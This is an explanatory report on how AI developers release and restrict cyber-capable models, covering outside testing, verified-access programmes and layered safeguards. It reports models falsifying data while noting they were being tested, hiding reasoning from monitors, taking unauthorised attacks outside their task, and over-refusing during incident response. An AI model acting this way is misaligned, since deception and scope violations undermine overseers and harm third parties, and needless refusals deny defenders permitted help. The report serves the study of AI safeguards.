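A developer that delays a model loses money and falls behind its rivals. Axios noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models in the week OpenAI released Astra. The executives who face that pressure also decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and at OpenAI they choose the group that advises them.

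OpenAI's conduct in August is evidence that AI companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. The company delayed its own research, published an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model, and informed the US government. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had done so voluntarily. Resisting commercial pressure is harder when a safeguard looks weaker shortly before launch, which also happened with Astra.

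Astra tended to write less of the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and what it wrote revealed less. OpenAI released the model anyway because other tests indicated that Astra was more likely to follow safety restrictions. The company promised not to accept further deterioration "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit. Better behaviour may well outweigh weaker monitoring, but outsiders could not check that judgement against a limit set in advance.

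Timing also made outside scrutiny harder. OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient, while it was still testing them for weaknesses with a new round of attacks. It published the detailed evidence two days later, when it released Astra. The public saw only a summary of the Safeguards Report because the full version contains information that could help attackers. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the published evidence to stress that a test without failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings.

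### What outside testers could check

Independent testers can reduce this dependence on the company's word, but OpenAI commits to outside evaluation of a model's abilities only if it decides that deeper testing is warranted, and only "when available and feasible". It gave several organisations access to Astra, but how much time and access they had varied considerably.

Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deception by AI models, tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days. On two of those days it had high-volume access and could read the model's reasoning. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, but the transcripts often included remarks that it was being tested. Because of those remarks and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

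AISI also had limited time. It measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but could not finish testing evasion during longer tasks that involve tools. In some long cyber simulations, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. AISI warned that if summaries were missing like this in normal use, it could undermine monitoring that relied on them.

Four private companies that specialise in attacking safeguards could see more of the system, because their testing interface showed which layer of protection had blocked a request. Some of their methods came from work on earlier OpenAI models. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. This is useful evidence that the safeguards are hard to break, although OpenAI set the criteria.

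The most informative outside test of Astra found a weakness that OpenAI's own test had missed. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra never attacked the decoy targets. AISI gave the model difficult simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't cover internet use, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, including attacks on open-source projects. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated, so it might behave differently on a real network. OpenAI published AISI's result, but AISI had no power to delay the release because of it.

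### The promise to pause

Beyond promising a review, Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. It withdrew that unilateral commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its scaling policy. Its reason, which Axios quotes from the policy, was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

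The argument depends on what rivals would do. If they kept going at the same speed, a careful developer that stopped would fall behind, and less careful companies would build the most capable models. But every developer can say this about the others, and if all accept it, none will stop. The argument is also weaker for short pauses, because a leading developer that spends a few weeks repairing a test system is unlikely to lose its place in the field. In November, nine months after it withdrew the commitment, Anthropic accepted a six-week delay to its next model.

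Anthropic still supports a collective pause in AI development and called for a global one in June, in a post that also warned about models improving themselves. The Risk Reports are a more modest substitute for the old promise. GovAI explains that Anthropic can use them to say that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if Anthropic itself decides to proceed.

OpenAI still has a written instruction to halt development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it too makes an exception for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.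 These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

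## Who is admitted to restricted programmes

A company that releases a model only to approved users can pick the organisations whose software and services the most people depend on, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing and Google largely does for its Fairwind Program. Or it can invite applications and check who the applicants are, as OpenAI did for Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. When OpenAI expanded that programme in April 2026, a week after Glasswing began, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

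### Project Glasswing

Most of the eleven launch partners that received Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April supply products that other companies rely on. Broadcom and NVIDIA design chips, Cisco makes network equipment, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The other six were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Nolan reports that the about 40 other organisations admitted at the launch could scan open-source code as well as their own systems. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists a price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. The company also promised up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use during the preview.

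Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations Anthropic had not chosen spent the next two months lobbying for access. Even CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, reportedly had no access in April (Tech Brew, 2026).

The programme grew fourfold on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations from more than 15 countries. Many were in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic did not name the new members, but SecurityWeek found that several had announced their own membership. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the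 European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those admitted.

Anthropic's test for membership was whether a successful attack on an organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours software suppliers over users. An attack on a regional hospital would never affect that many people, but an attack on the company that writes the records system for thousands of hospitals might. Fixing a flaw in that system also protects every hospital that installs the patch, so admitting a few suppliers protects many users. But outsiders can't check how Anthropic applied the test without a list of members or the estimates behind their selection.

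In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as the 200 members it had admitted.

Ten days after the expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the model that Glasswing members had just begun to receive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. When a programme admits organisations, its operator may not know the nationality of each person who logs in. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies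 to consider whether they needed controls to check this. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google also gives priority to important organisations but asks them to apply. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the intended members as high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. They apply through the staff who manage their Google Cloud account, and Google refers those without an account to its instructions for new Cloud customers. Google then checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct.

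Members must give each user a separate login, use phishing-resistant authentication and control who has access. Only their internal cybersecurity, incident-response and penetration-testing teams may use Google's specialised cyber model, and members must track which employees use it and how. Members may not share, redistribute or sell access, and may do dual-use work only for defence or academic research.

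Under these rules Google vets each organisation, which then vets its own people. This is practical for a programme with more than 650 members, since a hospital group knows its security team far better than Google does. But if one member vets its people carelessly, someone who should not have access can get it.

### Admission to Daybreak, step by step

An individual who wants to join Daybreak must first secure their account. OpenAI requires a paid plan and a setting called Advanced Account Security, which turns off passwords, login codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery. The applicant must register at least two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device that stores a secret and has to be at hand during login. Nobody can copy the secret off the device, and the key works only with the genuine website. This makes the login phishing-resistant,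 meaning that a criminal can't get into the account by luring the user to a fake login page.

OpenAI introduced these requirements in stages. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) made Advanced Account Security compulsory from 1 June for individuals who used the company's most capable and permissive models. In August OpenAI announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware keys from 1 September, though existing users had until 1 October. A key lets OpenAI check that the person signing in has the device the approved user registered, but the user may have lent it to someone, and a key doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the computer after login.

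The applicant can start the identity check only when the account is secure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* notes that applicants have to share extended personal information, and OpenAI turns away anyone under 18. A successful check links the account to a real, named adult, so that person will find it harder to return under another name after a ban, and investigators will know whom to look for. The check does not establish intent, because someone with a genuine passport and no criminal record may still plan an attack, or may be honest on the day of the check and change later.

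The applicant then selects the hardware key to use for Daybreak and waits for a decision. Completing every step does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community.

Organisations apply through a separate process that starts with a form. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the verification company Persona then emails the organisation's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check. Such a check can establish that a company exists and that the applicant is entitled to act for it. OpenAI then reviews whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, and decides which of Daybreak's two tiers it may use. The upper tier is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions for individuals. Early participants included the security company SpecterOps and US Bank, and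 OpenAI also gave one of its specialised models to government testers in the United States and Britain.

An approved firm can still have a dishonest employee, or a supplier whose login a criminal has stolen. OpenAI deals with this mainly by limiting how many people have access. Daybreak stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular users or projects. Upper-tier organisations must make everyone sign in through the company's own login system, so that an employee who leaves can lose access to Daybreak along with everything else. For GPT-6 Cyber, software must by default connect to the model from an approved network address, so a stolen credential is of little use to someone outside the company's network.

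Applicants also make legal promises. Daybreak users agree to a policy that forbids even dual-use work if they do it with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission they have. Organisations can attest that their login system is phishing-resistant instead of enrolling each employee in OpenAI's own scheme. An attestation doesn't prove that a claim is true, but it gives OpenAI clear grounds for removing a member who breaks the promise. What matters most in dual-use work is whether the user has permission to test the system, and OpenAI depends on these promises because it can't confirm that permission from a passport check or a company register.

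The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI told some individual users that it had fixed a technical fault in its verification process and removed their access, and that they would have to apply again. It apologised and said the error was its own. OpenAI did not say in the notice what the fault was or how many accounts it affected. The episode suggests that OpenAI had approved some people without verifying them properly, though it is not evidence of misuse.

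### How Anthropic verifies applicants

Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. Since October its Cyber Verification Program has offered Mythos models as well as the company's general ones, and applicants join one of three tiers. Anyone on a paid plan can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, by providing a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. The middle tier, Red Team Access, is for organisations that attack systems to test them, and Anthropic asks these organisations for evidence of their work.

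| Applicant for Red Team Access | Evidence Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| A company's own testing team | Proof of a security programme, such as a current certificate or a paid bug-bounty scheme at least 12 months old; the team's name, leader and size; confirmation that somebody with authority approves each test in advance; and certified testers, published work or a redacted report |
| An established testing firm | One proof in the firm's name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for a catalogued flaw |
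| A smaller testing firm | Business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months |
| A government testing team | The same as a company's own team, without the proof of a security programme |

A record of past work is better evidence of an applicant's purpose than a passport, because a criminal can't build such a record quickly. The evidence can still be weak, since an established firm may need only one recent credit for finding a flaw. Requiring a record also means that a firm in its first year will usually have to wait, however good its testers are.

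The organisation must also attest that it uses phishing-resistant login, has run background checks, controls the devices its testers use and restricts outgoing network traffic. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to a model. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, although demand has delayed Red Team decisions.

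For the highest tier, Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth together with the US government. But members of Glasswing, whom Anthropic picked for their importance, move into this tier without a new review for current models.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

A small group of outsiders began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which recounts a story Bloomberg first reported on 21 April. The group met in a private Discord chat, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using that member's access and information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from the AI-training company Mercor. It then used the model regularly for two weeks, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

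There is good evidence that this happened. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence of any effect beyond those systems. A week later, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that there were three intruders and relayed Anthropic's statement that it had revoked their access. The main evidence that the group did no harm is its own account.

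Glasswing's selection rules could not have prevented this, because the contractor worked for Anthropic, not for an organisation Anthropic had selected. Phishing-resistant login might not have helped either, since the contractor apparently had valid access. Limiting each contractor to the models needed for the job would have been more useful, as would an alert when an unexpected account started using the company's most restricted model. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned of the intrusion from someone outside the company.

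David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group got in. His point about numbers is stronger, because 200 organisations with 25 users each would comply with Anthropic's current caps and still total 5,000 people. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 people per organisation and Specialized Access to 25, and an organisation that exceeds its cap through Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it complies.

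Approval is also weak evidence that an organisation will handle the model well. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that companies need their own guardrails because a vendor's approval does not make them ready.

### Access through other companies' products

If a vetted company resells its access or builds the model into a product, customers the developer has never checked can use the model, even though nothing has leaked. Customers who can write their own instructions may be able to do almost everything an approved user can.

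OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell, embed or pass on access, and refers companies that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns of limits on permissive models when customers connect through another company's platform or have an agreement that OpenAI will not store their data. In both cases, OpenAI may be unable to see who the user is or what the request is for.

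Anthropic permits some use on behalf of customers but requires a separate approval for each service or product. In what it calls a managed service, the approved company's staff run the model and give the customer a finished report or patch. Anthropic also accepts applications for products in which customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers give the model instructions.

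Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when someone can steer the model directly, so a customer who receives only a patch or an alert is a much smaller risk. This argument is sound for patches but weaker for products that list flaws, because a list is also useful to someone who submits code stolen from another company. Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, is for code that the customer owns, but ownership is hard to verify from the code alone.

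### The dispute over exclusion

Each of these arrangements excludes some defenders, who may then face attackers with comparable tools. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A security company without access may lose business to a rival that has it. The developers also have a commercial interest in restricting access, since it lets them sell a model they consider too dangerous for general release. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing" a week after OpenAI introduced its own restricted security model.

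OpenAI had addressed this complaint in April, before Axios made it. It wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly apply by automated means. Daybreak lets unknown researchers apply on the same terms as famous ones. But whether an applicant can strengthen the security community is a matter of judgement, and support staff can neither overturn a failed verification nor explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but honest applicants who are rejected cannot find out which criterion was the problem.

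Some defenders can't get access because of the country they live in. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. In October Anthropic published its reasons for turning organisations away, which include their legal environment and the risks that somebody will divert the model's abilities or that a government will compel them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These risks are real, and a company can't remove them by improving its own security, but an honest hospital operator may still have to go without access because of its government. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad.

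Small firms have more ways to get access than in April, when Glasswing admitted almost only large organisations. They can apply for the lower tier of either company's verification programme. They can also benefit from Anthropic's Mythos indirectly, because security companies can build it into products that small firms already use, and Claude Security can scan a customer's code with Mythos without giving the customer the model. But when Anthropic added Mythos to the scanner in August, only customers on its Enterprise plan could use it. The firms that most need help may therefore be the last to get it, since Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hurt smaller companies disproportionately.

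Open-source maintainers are often unpaid, even though their code can be as important as any company's. Anthropic gave $4 million at Glasswing's launch. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists $2.5 million for the security groups Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. In August Anthropic added a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers patch flaws, automate the work or make their projects more resistant to attack. Credits pay for model use but not for volunteers' time, which limits their value to maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle. They help more when spent on finished patches than on further scans.

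Both companies also run schemes for individual maintainers. OpenAI's scheme, Codex for Open Source, had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 projects by April, and selected maintainers of critical projects can also get credits and conditional access to OpenAI's security tool. Anthropic judges applicants to its equivalent scheme partly by how many other projects depend on theirs. It requires a GitHub account at least two years old and public contributions within the past 90 days, which keeps out people who create an account just to get access. Applicants must also live where Anthropic offers Claude and be free of US export controls and sanctions, so a maintainer in an excluded country can't join, however widely their code is used.

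## What admitted users may do

Approved users get fewer refusals and blocks, but developers still limit the tasks they may give a model and the systems they may test with it. OpenAI and Anthropic relax these limits in steps. Developers usually require a defensive purpose, which means the work must protect systems the user owns or is authorised to test.

### How a purpose becomes a rule

A developer can write rules about the kind of task, the user's authority over the target, and the user's job, but it can't directly observe the user's purpose.

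Rules about tasks are the easiest to enforce, because a classifier can often recognise the task from the request. In May OpenAI listed malicious acts that its safeguards would block even for verified users: stealing login details, hiding from a system's defenders, keeping access to a compromised machine, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. Anthropic (2026) told a customer in a September email that it would block ransomware development whatever the customer's status. These rules suit acts that hardly any defender needs. They are harder to apply to a red team, which imitates an attacker to test whether an organisation would notice an intrusion, and so has to hide to make the exercise realistic.

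A rule about authorisation can distinguish a tester from an attacker who sends the same request. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems, applications, accounts, networks or data that users "own, operate, or are explicitly authorized to test or analyze". The word "operate" would cover a hospital that runs a records system belonging to its supplier. But in its FAQ, OpenAI forbids testing systems that users neither own nor have explicit authorisation to test. A cautious hospital would therefore get the supplier's written permission.

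A web address doesn't show a model who owns the site or who has permission to attack it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (June 2026) announced plans to give the safeguards more information about the specific systems that customers operate or protect. A safeguard could then compare the target of a request with the customer's own systems. Customers can already set permissions that help keep an agent to approved systems and actions, but a dishonest customer could approve systems it has no permission to attack.

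Job-based rules are practical for employers, who know what their staff do. Google, for example, limits which of a member's teams may use its specialised cyber model. But a job title is weak evidence that a particular request is legitimate, since a professional tester can also attack a system without permission. Developers therefore combine the three kinds of rule and rely on the admission checks to make false claims riskier.

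### One request at the levels of May 2026

On 7 May OpenAI described three levels of access, which Daybreak Blue and Red later replaced. At the lowest level, anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. At the second, verified defenders could use the same model, with classifiers that blocked fewer requests, to review code, sort reported flaws by urgency, analyse malware, write rules that detect attacks, and check that patches worked. The top level was a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cyber-permissive model, meaning one trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI offered it to defenders of critical infrastructure for specialised work such as penetration testing and red teaming.

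OpenAI published an example to show the difference. A user asked for written instructions and a working demonstration of a publicly catalogued flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. Defenders use such demonstrations to check that a patch has fixed the flaw.

For a user with default access, the system flagged the conversation as a possible cybersecurity risk and showed how to apply for verified access. If the request reached the model, GPT-5.5 declined to write the exploit but offered safer help, such as a tool for finding affected versions of the software. For a verified user, the same model built a deliberately vulnerable server, wrote an exploit for it and documented both.

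The user then asked for a test of the exploit on a live website, using a harmless command that reports the machine's operating system. GPT-5.5 with verified access did not write the test, but offered to help check whether the user's own systems were exposed, without exploiting anything. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the live site. The published result shows it breaking into a local test server, so the example is evidence that the model would prepare a live attack, but not that it carried one out.

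OpenAI separated the middle and top levels by target, because a mistake in a laboratory affects only the laboratory. But verified users already had the exploit from the first request, and the model could not stop them from running it by hand against someone else's website. The refusal at the middle level therefore limited the model's own actions more than what a determined user could do with its help.

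The published request at the top access level included a web address but no evidence that the user had permission to test the site. OpenAI paired this access with stronger verification and account controls, so it had to judge the user's authority mostly before the conversation began.

The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5 but was not meant to be much more capable. The full version, which OpenAI released on 22 June, also gave users with top-level access a more capable model. It scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

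### Why removing the outer safeguards changed so little

In August OpenAI replaced the May levels with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue took away the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. To measure the difference, OpenAI tested how often each model would respond to advanced requests. These included combining several flaws into one attack, getting past a login, and gaining more control of a machine than an account should have. OpenAI reported these results:

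| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because a request to Sol has to get past both the system-level safeguards and the model's own training. Without the system-level safeguards, Sol still completed only 2% of the requests. If both conditions used the same requests, those safeguards had been stopping about a quarter of the few that Sol would otherwise have completed. They may also have blocked many more that Sol would have refused anyway. OpenAI had to train a different model to raise the completion rate substantially.

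The test consists of advanced requests of the kind Red is for, while Blue is meant for tasks such as malware analysis and incident response, so the result doesn't mean that Blue is useless. According to OpenAI, the system-level safeguards can also block legitimate defensive work. Removing them may help much more with that work than with advanced requests, but the test's completion rates don't measure this.

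The test also measures only how often models "will respond", as OpenAI puts it, so a high score does not show that the answers worked. On other tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and at finding zero-days and judging their severity, but worse at discovering and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to reports that were sometimes too short. Sol with Blue also did best on ExploitBench in the standard setting, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI gave the models twice as many turns. An approved user may therefore need the permissive model for one part of a job and the general model for another.

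A high completion rate also does not show that a model can tell authorised work from crime, since a model that answered everything would score 100%. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the user asked for a program that would get past a Mac's protections and read private data stored by the Chrome browser. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol both with and without Blue. The published request did not mention permission from the computer's owner, and such a program could be used to steal login details, which OpenAI had promised in May to keep blocking. A penetration tester might have a good reason to show a client that such a theft was possible. The example suggests that OpenAI relies heavily at the Red level on having approved the right customer.

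### The current tiers

The lower tiers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes cover similar work. The table uses the task descriptions that OpenAI and Anthropic give their customers.

| Access | Main permitted tasks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI without Daybreak | Planning for possible attacks while designing software; reviewing and patching code; general defence |
| Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code; sorting reported flaws by urgency; analysing malware; writing detection rules; responding to incidents; checking patches |
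| Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, both with authorisation |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Daily security operations; incident response; malware analysis; detection rules; sorting and confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, including imitation of particular attackers' methods |

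Anthropic's Specialized Access is the tier above these. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *Anthropic открыла три уровня доступа к сильнейшим кибервозможностям Claude*, that its users may work even on power grids, banks and flight-control systems. A failed test on these systems could harm many people outside the organisation that authorised it, which is a good reason to keep this work separate from ordinary penetration testing.

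At OpenAI, the tier no longer settles how much a given model will refuse. OpenAI now applies these rules:

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
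| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A Blue user who switches from GPT-6 Sol to the newer GPT-6.2 Sol may therefore get more refusals. OpenAI presumably wants stronger checks on customers before it loosens the safeguards on its newest models. This is hardest on independent researchers, who can apply for Blue but not normally for Red. They can use GPT-6.2 Astra only as ordinary customers do, with more refusals than an approved company gets.

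These rules are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement of 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI was extending early access to Astra, through Blue, to individual researchers and more organisations. Under the current rules, Blue reduces refusals on Astra only in organisations that also have Red. Either OpenAI has since narrowed the access or the early users have a separate arrangement.

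Even an approved user with the right model has to turn on reduced refusals. In Codex this setting is off by default, and the standard safeguards apply until the user turns it on. This protects against accidental use of reduced refusals, but an approved user may get a refusal just because the setting is off.

### Fable, Mythos and Argon

Fable and Mythos share a model, and Anthropic divides access mainly by giving them different safeguards. Fable's safeguards block most cybersecurity work, including some secure coding that they block by mistake. Anthropic says it is still trying to reduce these mistakes.

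Until October, Anthropic's verification programme offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos was mainly for members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic expected those members to use it to find flaws in their own software, examine compiled programs without the source code, protect staff devices and carry out penetration tests. Every tier of the programme now includes Mythos, so a hospital's incident responder can use the same model as a professional penetration tester, but with more restrictions.

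This gives defenders in the lowest tier a stronger model than they would otherwise get. It also makes the safeguards more important, because a request they wrongly let through reaches Mythos. OpenAI withholds its specialised models from Blue users, so a classifier's mistake can't give those users GPT-5.6-Cyber. But a Blue user with a legitimate need for that model has to apply for Red.

Kovacs reports that Google gives vetted defenders Argon without cyber guardrails. This access is less restricted than either company's lower tiers. It avoids delays from blocked legitimate requests, but leaves fewer technical barriers to stop a member who breaks the programme's rules.

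Argon may still refuse some requests even "without cyber guardrails". OpenAI's results with Sol show that a model can keep refusing after its developer removes the system-level safeguards. If Google removed only those safeguards from Argon, the model's training could still prevent some work. Defenders comparing the programmes would learn more from completion rates on their own tasks than from a description of the safeguards.

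### The narrower release of GPT-6 Cyber

Red customers do not automatically get every specialised model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, it gave access only to selected Red customers and promised to include the rest over the following weeks. In the meantime, it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer and created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

The older model had reached only the High threshold, while GPT-6 Cyber reached Critical. Its results also show why OpenAI might want to start with few users. According to Shao, researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. A person with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use these exploits to take complete control of it, though an outsider would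 first need to get an account some other way.

It is less clear how much GPT-6 Cyber adds to Astra, which is on general release with stronger safeguards. OpenAI says the specialised model does better on most cyber tasks. Irregular, the outside laboratory, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, the separate approval restricts access to a model that OpenAI trained specifically for this work but that is only modestly more skilled than Astra.

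OpenAI also tried to train GPT-6 Cyber to follow the rule about authority. Riley describes a test in which the model had a difficult assignment and was surrounded by services that were easy to break into but outside its permitted scope. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no such attacks by GPT-6 Cyber when it was given the instructions. This training addresses unauthorised actions by the model, but not a user who falsely claims to have permission for the target.

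### Refusals during an incident

Blocks do the most harm when defenders are responding to an attack in progress. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that models refuse to decode disguised malware or explain a working exploit. The analyst then has to do the work by hand while the intruder may still be inside the network. Axios also reported in August, in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models.

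Bianco's main example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic work, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. Bianco says the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face's business is hosting such models, but most organisations would struggle to set one up during an attack. The account is second-hand, so it is better evidence that refusals can obstruct an investigation than of how much harm the delay caused.

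Approved users have complained too. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had met persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which failed to complete more than two in five advanced requests in the company's own test. OpenAI responded mainly by training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said the new model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort, and that fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI published his comments with the launch, so they are weak evidence that his experience was typical.

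Both companies also let approved users report mistakes. Users who think OpenAI has blocked clearly defensive work, or sent it to another model, can send its support team the error message, the time and a short description with confidential details removed. Anthropic has a form for false positives and reviews the particular block, but it first asks users to confirm that they used the approved account and stayed within the approved scope. These reports can help the companies correct repeated errors, but they are of little use during a live attack, when the analyst may need an answer within minutes.

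Incident responders are better off getting approval before they need it. Both Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access cover incident response and malware analysis. But a response team with only Blue access has to choose between OpenAI's newest models with standard safeguards and older ones that block less. Bianco advises organisations to track how often models refuse their work and to have a fallback for tasks their usual model won't do. A team could do this by testing each model in advance on its routine investigations, including the malware samples and exploit code it expects to see in a real incident.

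## Safeguards on general release against misuse, and how they are tested

Ordinary customers can use Astra and Fable without vetting, and both models have dangerous abilities that their developers have tried to block. Carefully vetting who joins Daybreak or Glasswing protects very little if an ordinary customer can get at those abilities with a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore place several safeguards between a request and its answer, and keep monitoring the account afterwards.

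### The path of a request

If someone without special access asks Astra to combine several flaws into a working attack, the first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests that its cyber policy forbids, including requests disguised by a jailbreak. Some of this training used simulated computer environments modelled on real use, because an agent can do harm through its actions even when its written answers look harmless.

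A separate system scans the conversation in two steps. According to OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks whether the conversation relates to cybersecurity or to biological and chemical risks. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner identifies what kind of threat the answer poses, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. For customers outside the trusted-access programme, these include chained exploits and large-scale automated searches for flaws. Running the slower model only on relevant conversations saves computing power, but the slower model never checks harmful conversations that the fast classifier misses.

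For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which examine the patterns of numbers inside the model while it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while another check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A disguised request may still produce recognisable patterns inside the model, so this method could catch it. OpenAI has to train new activation classifiers for each model because the patterns differ between models.

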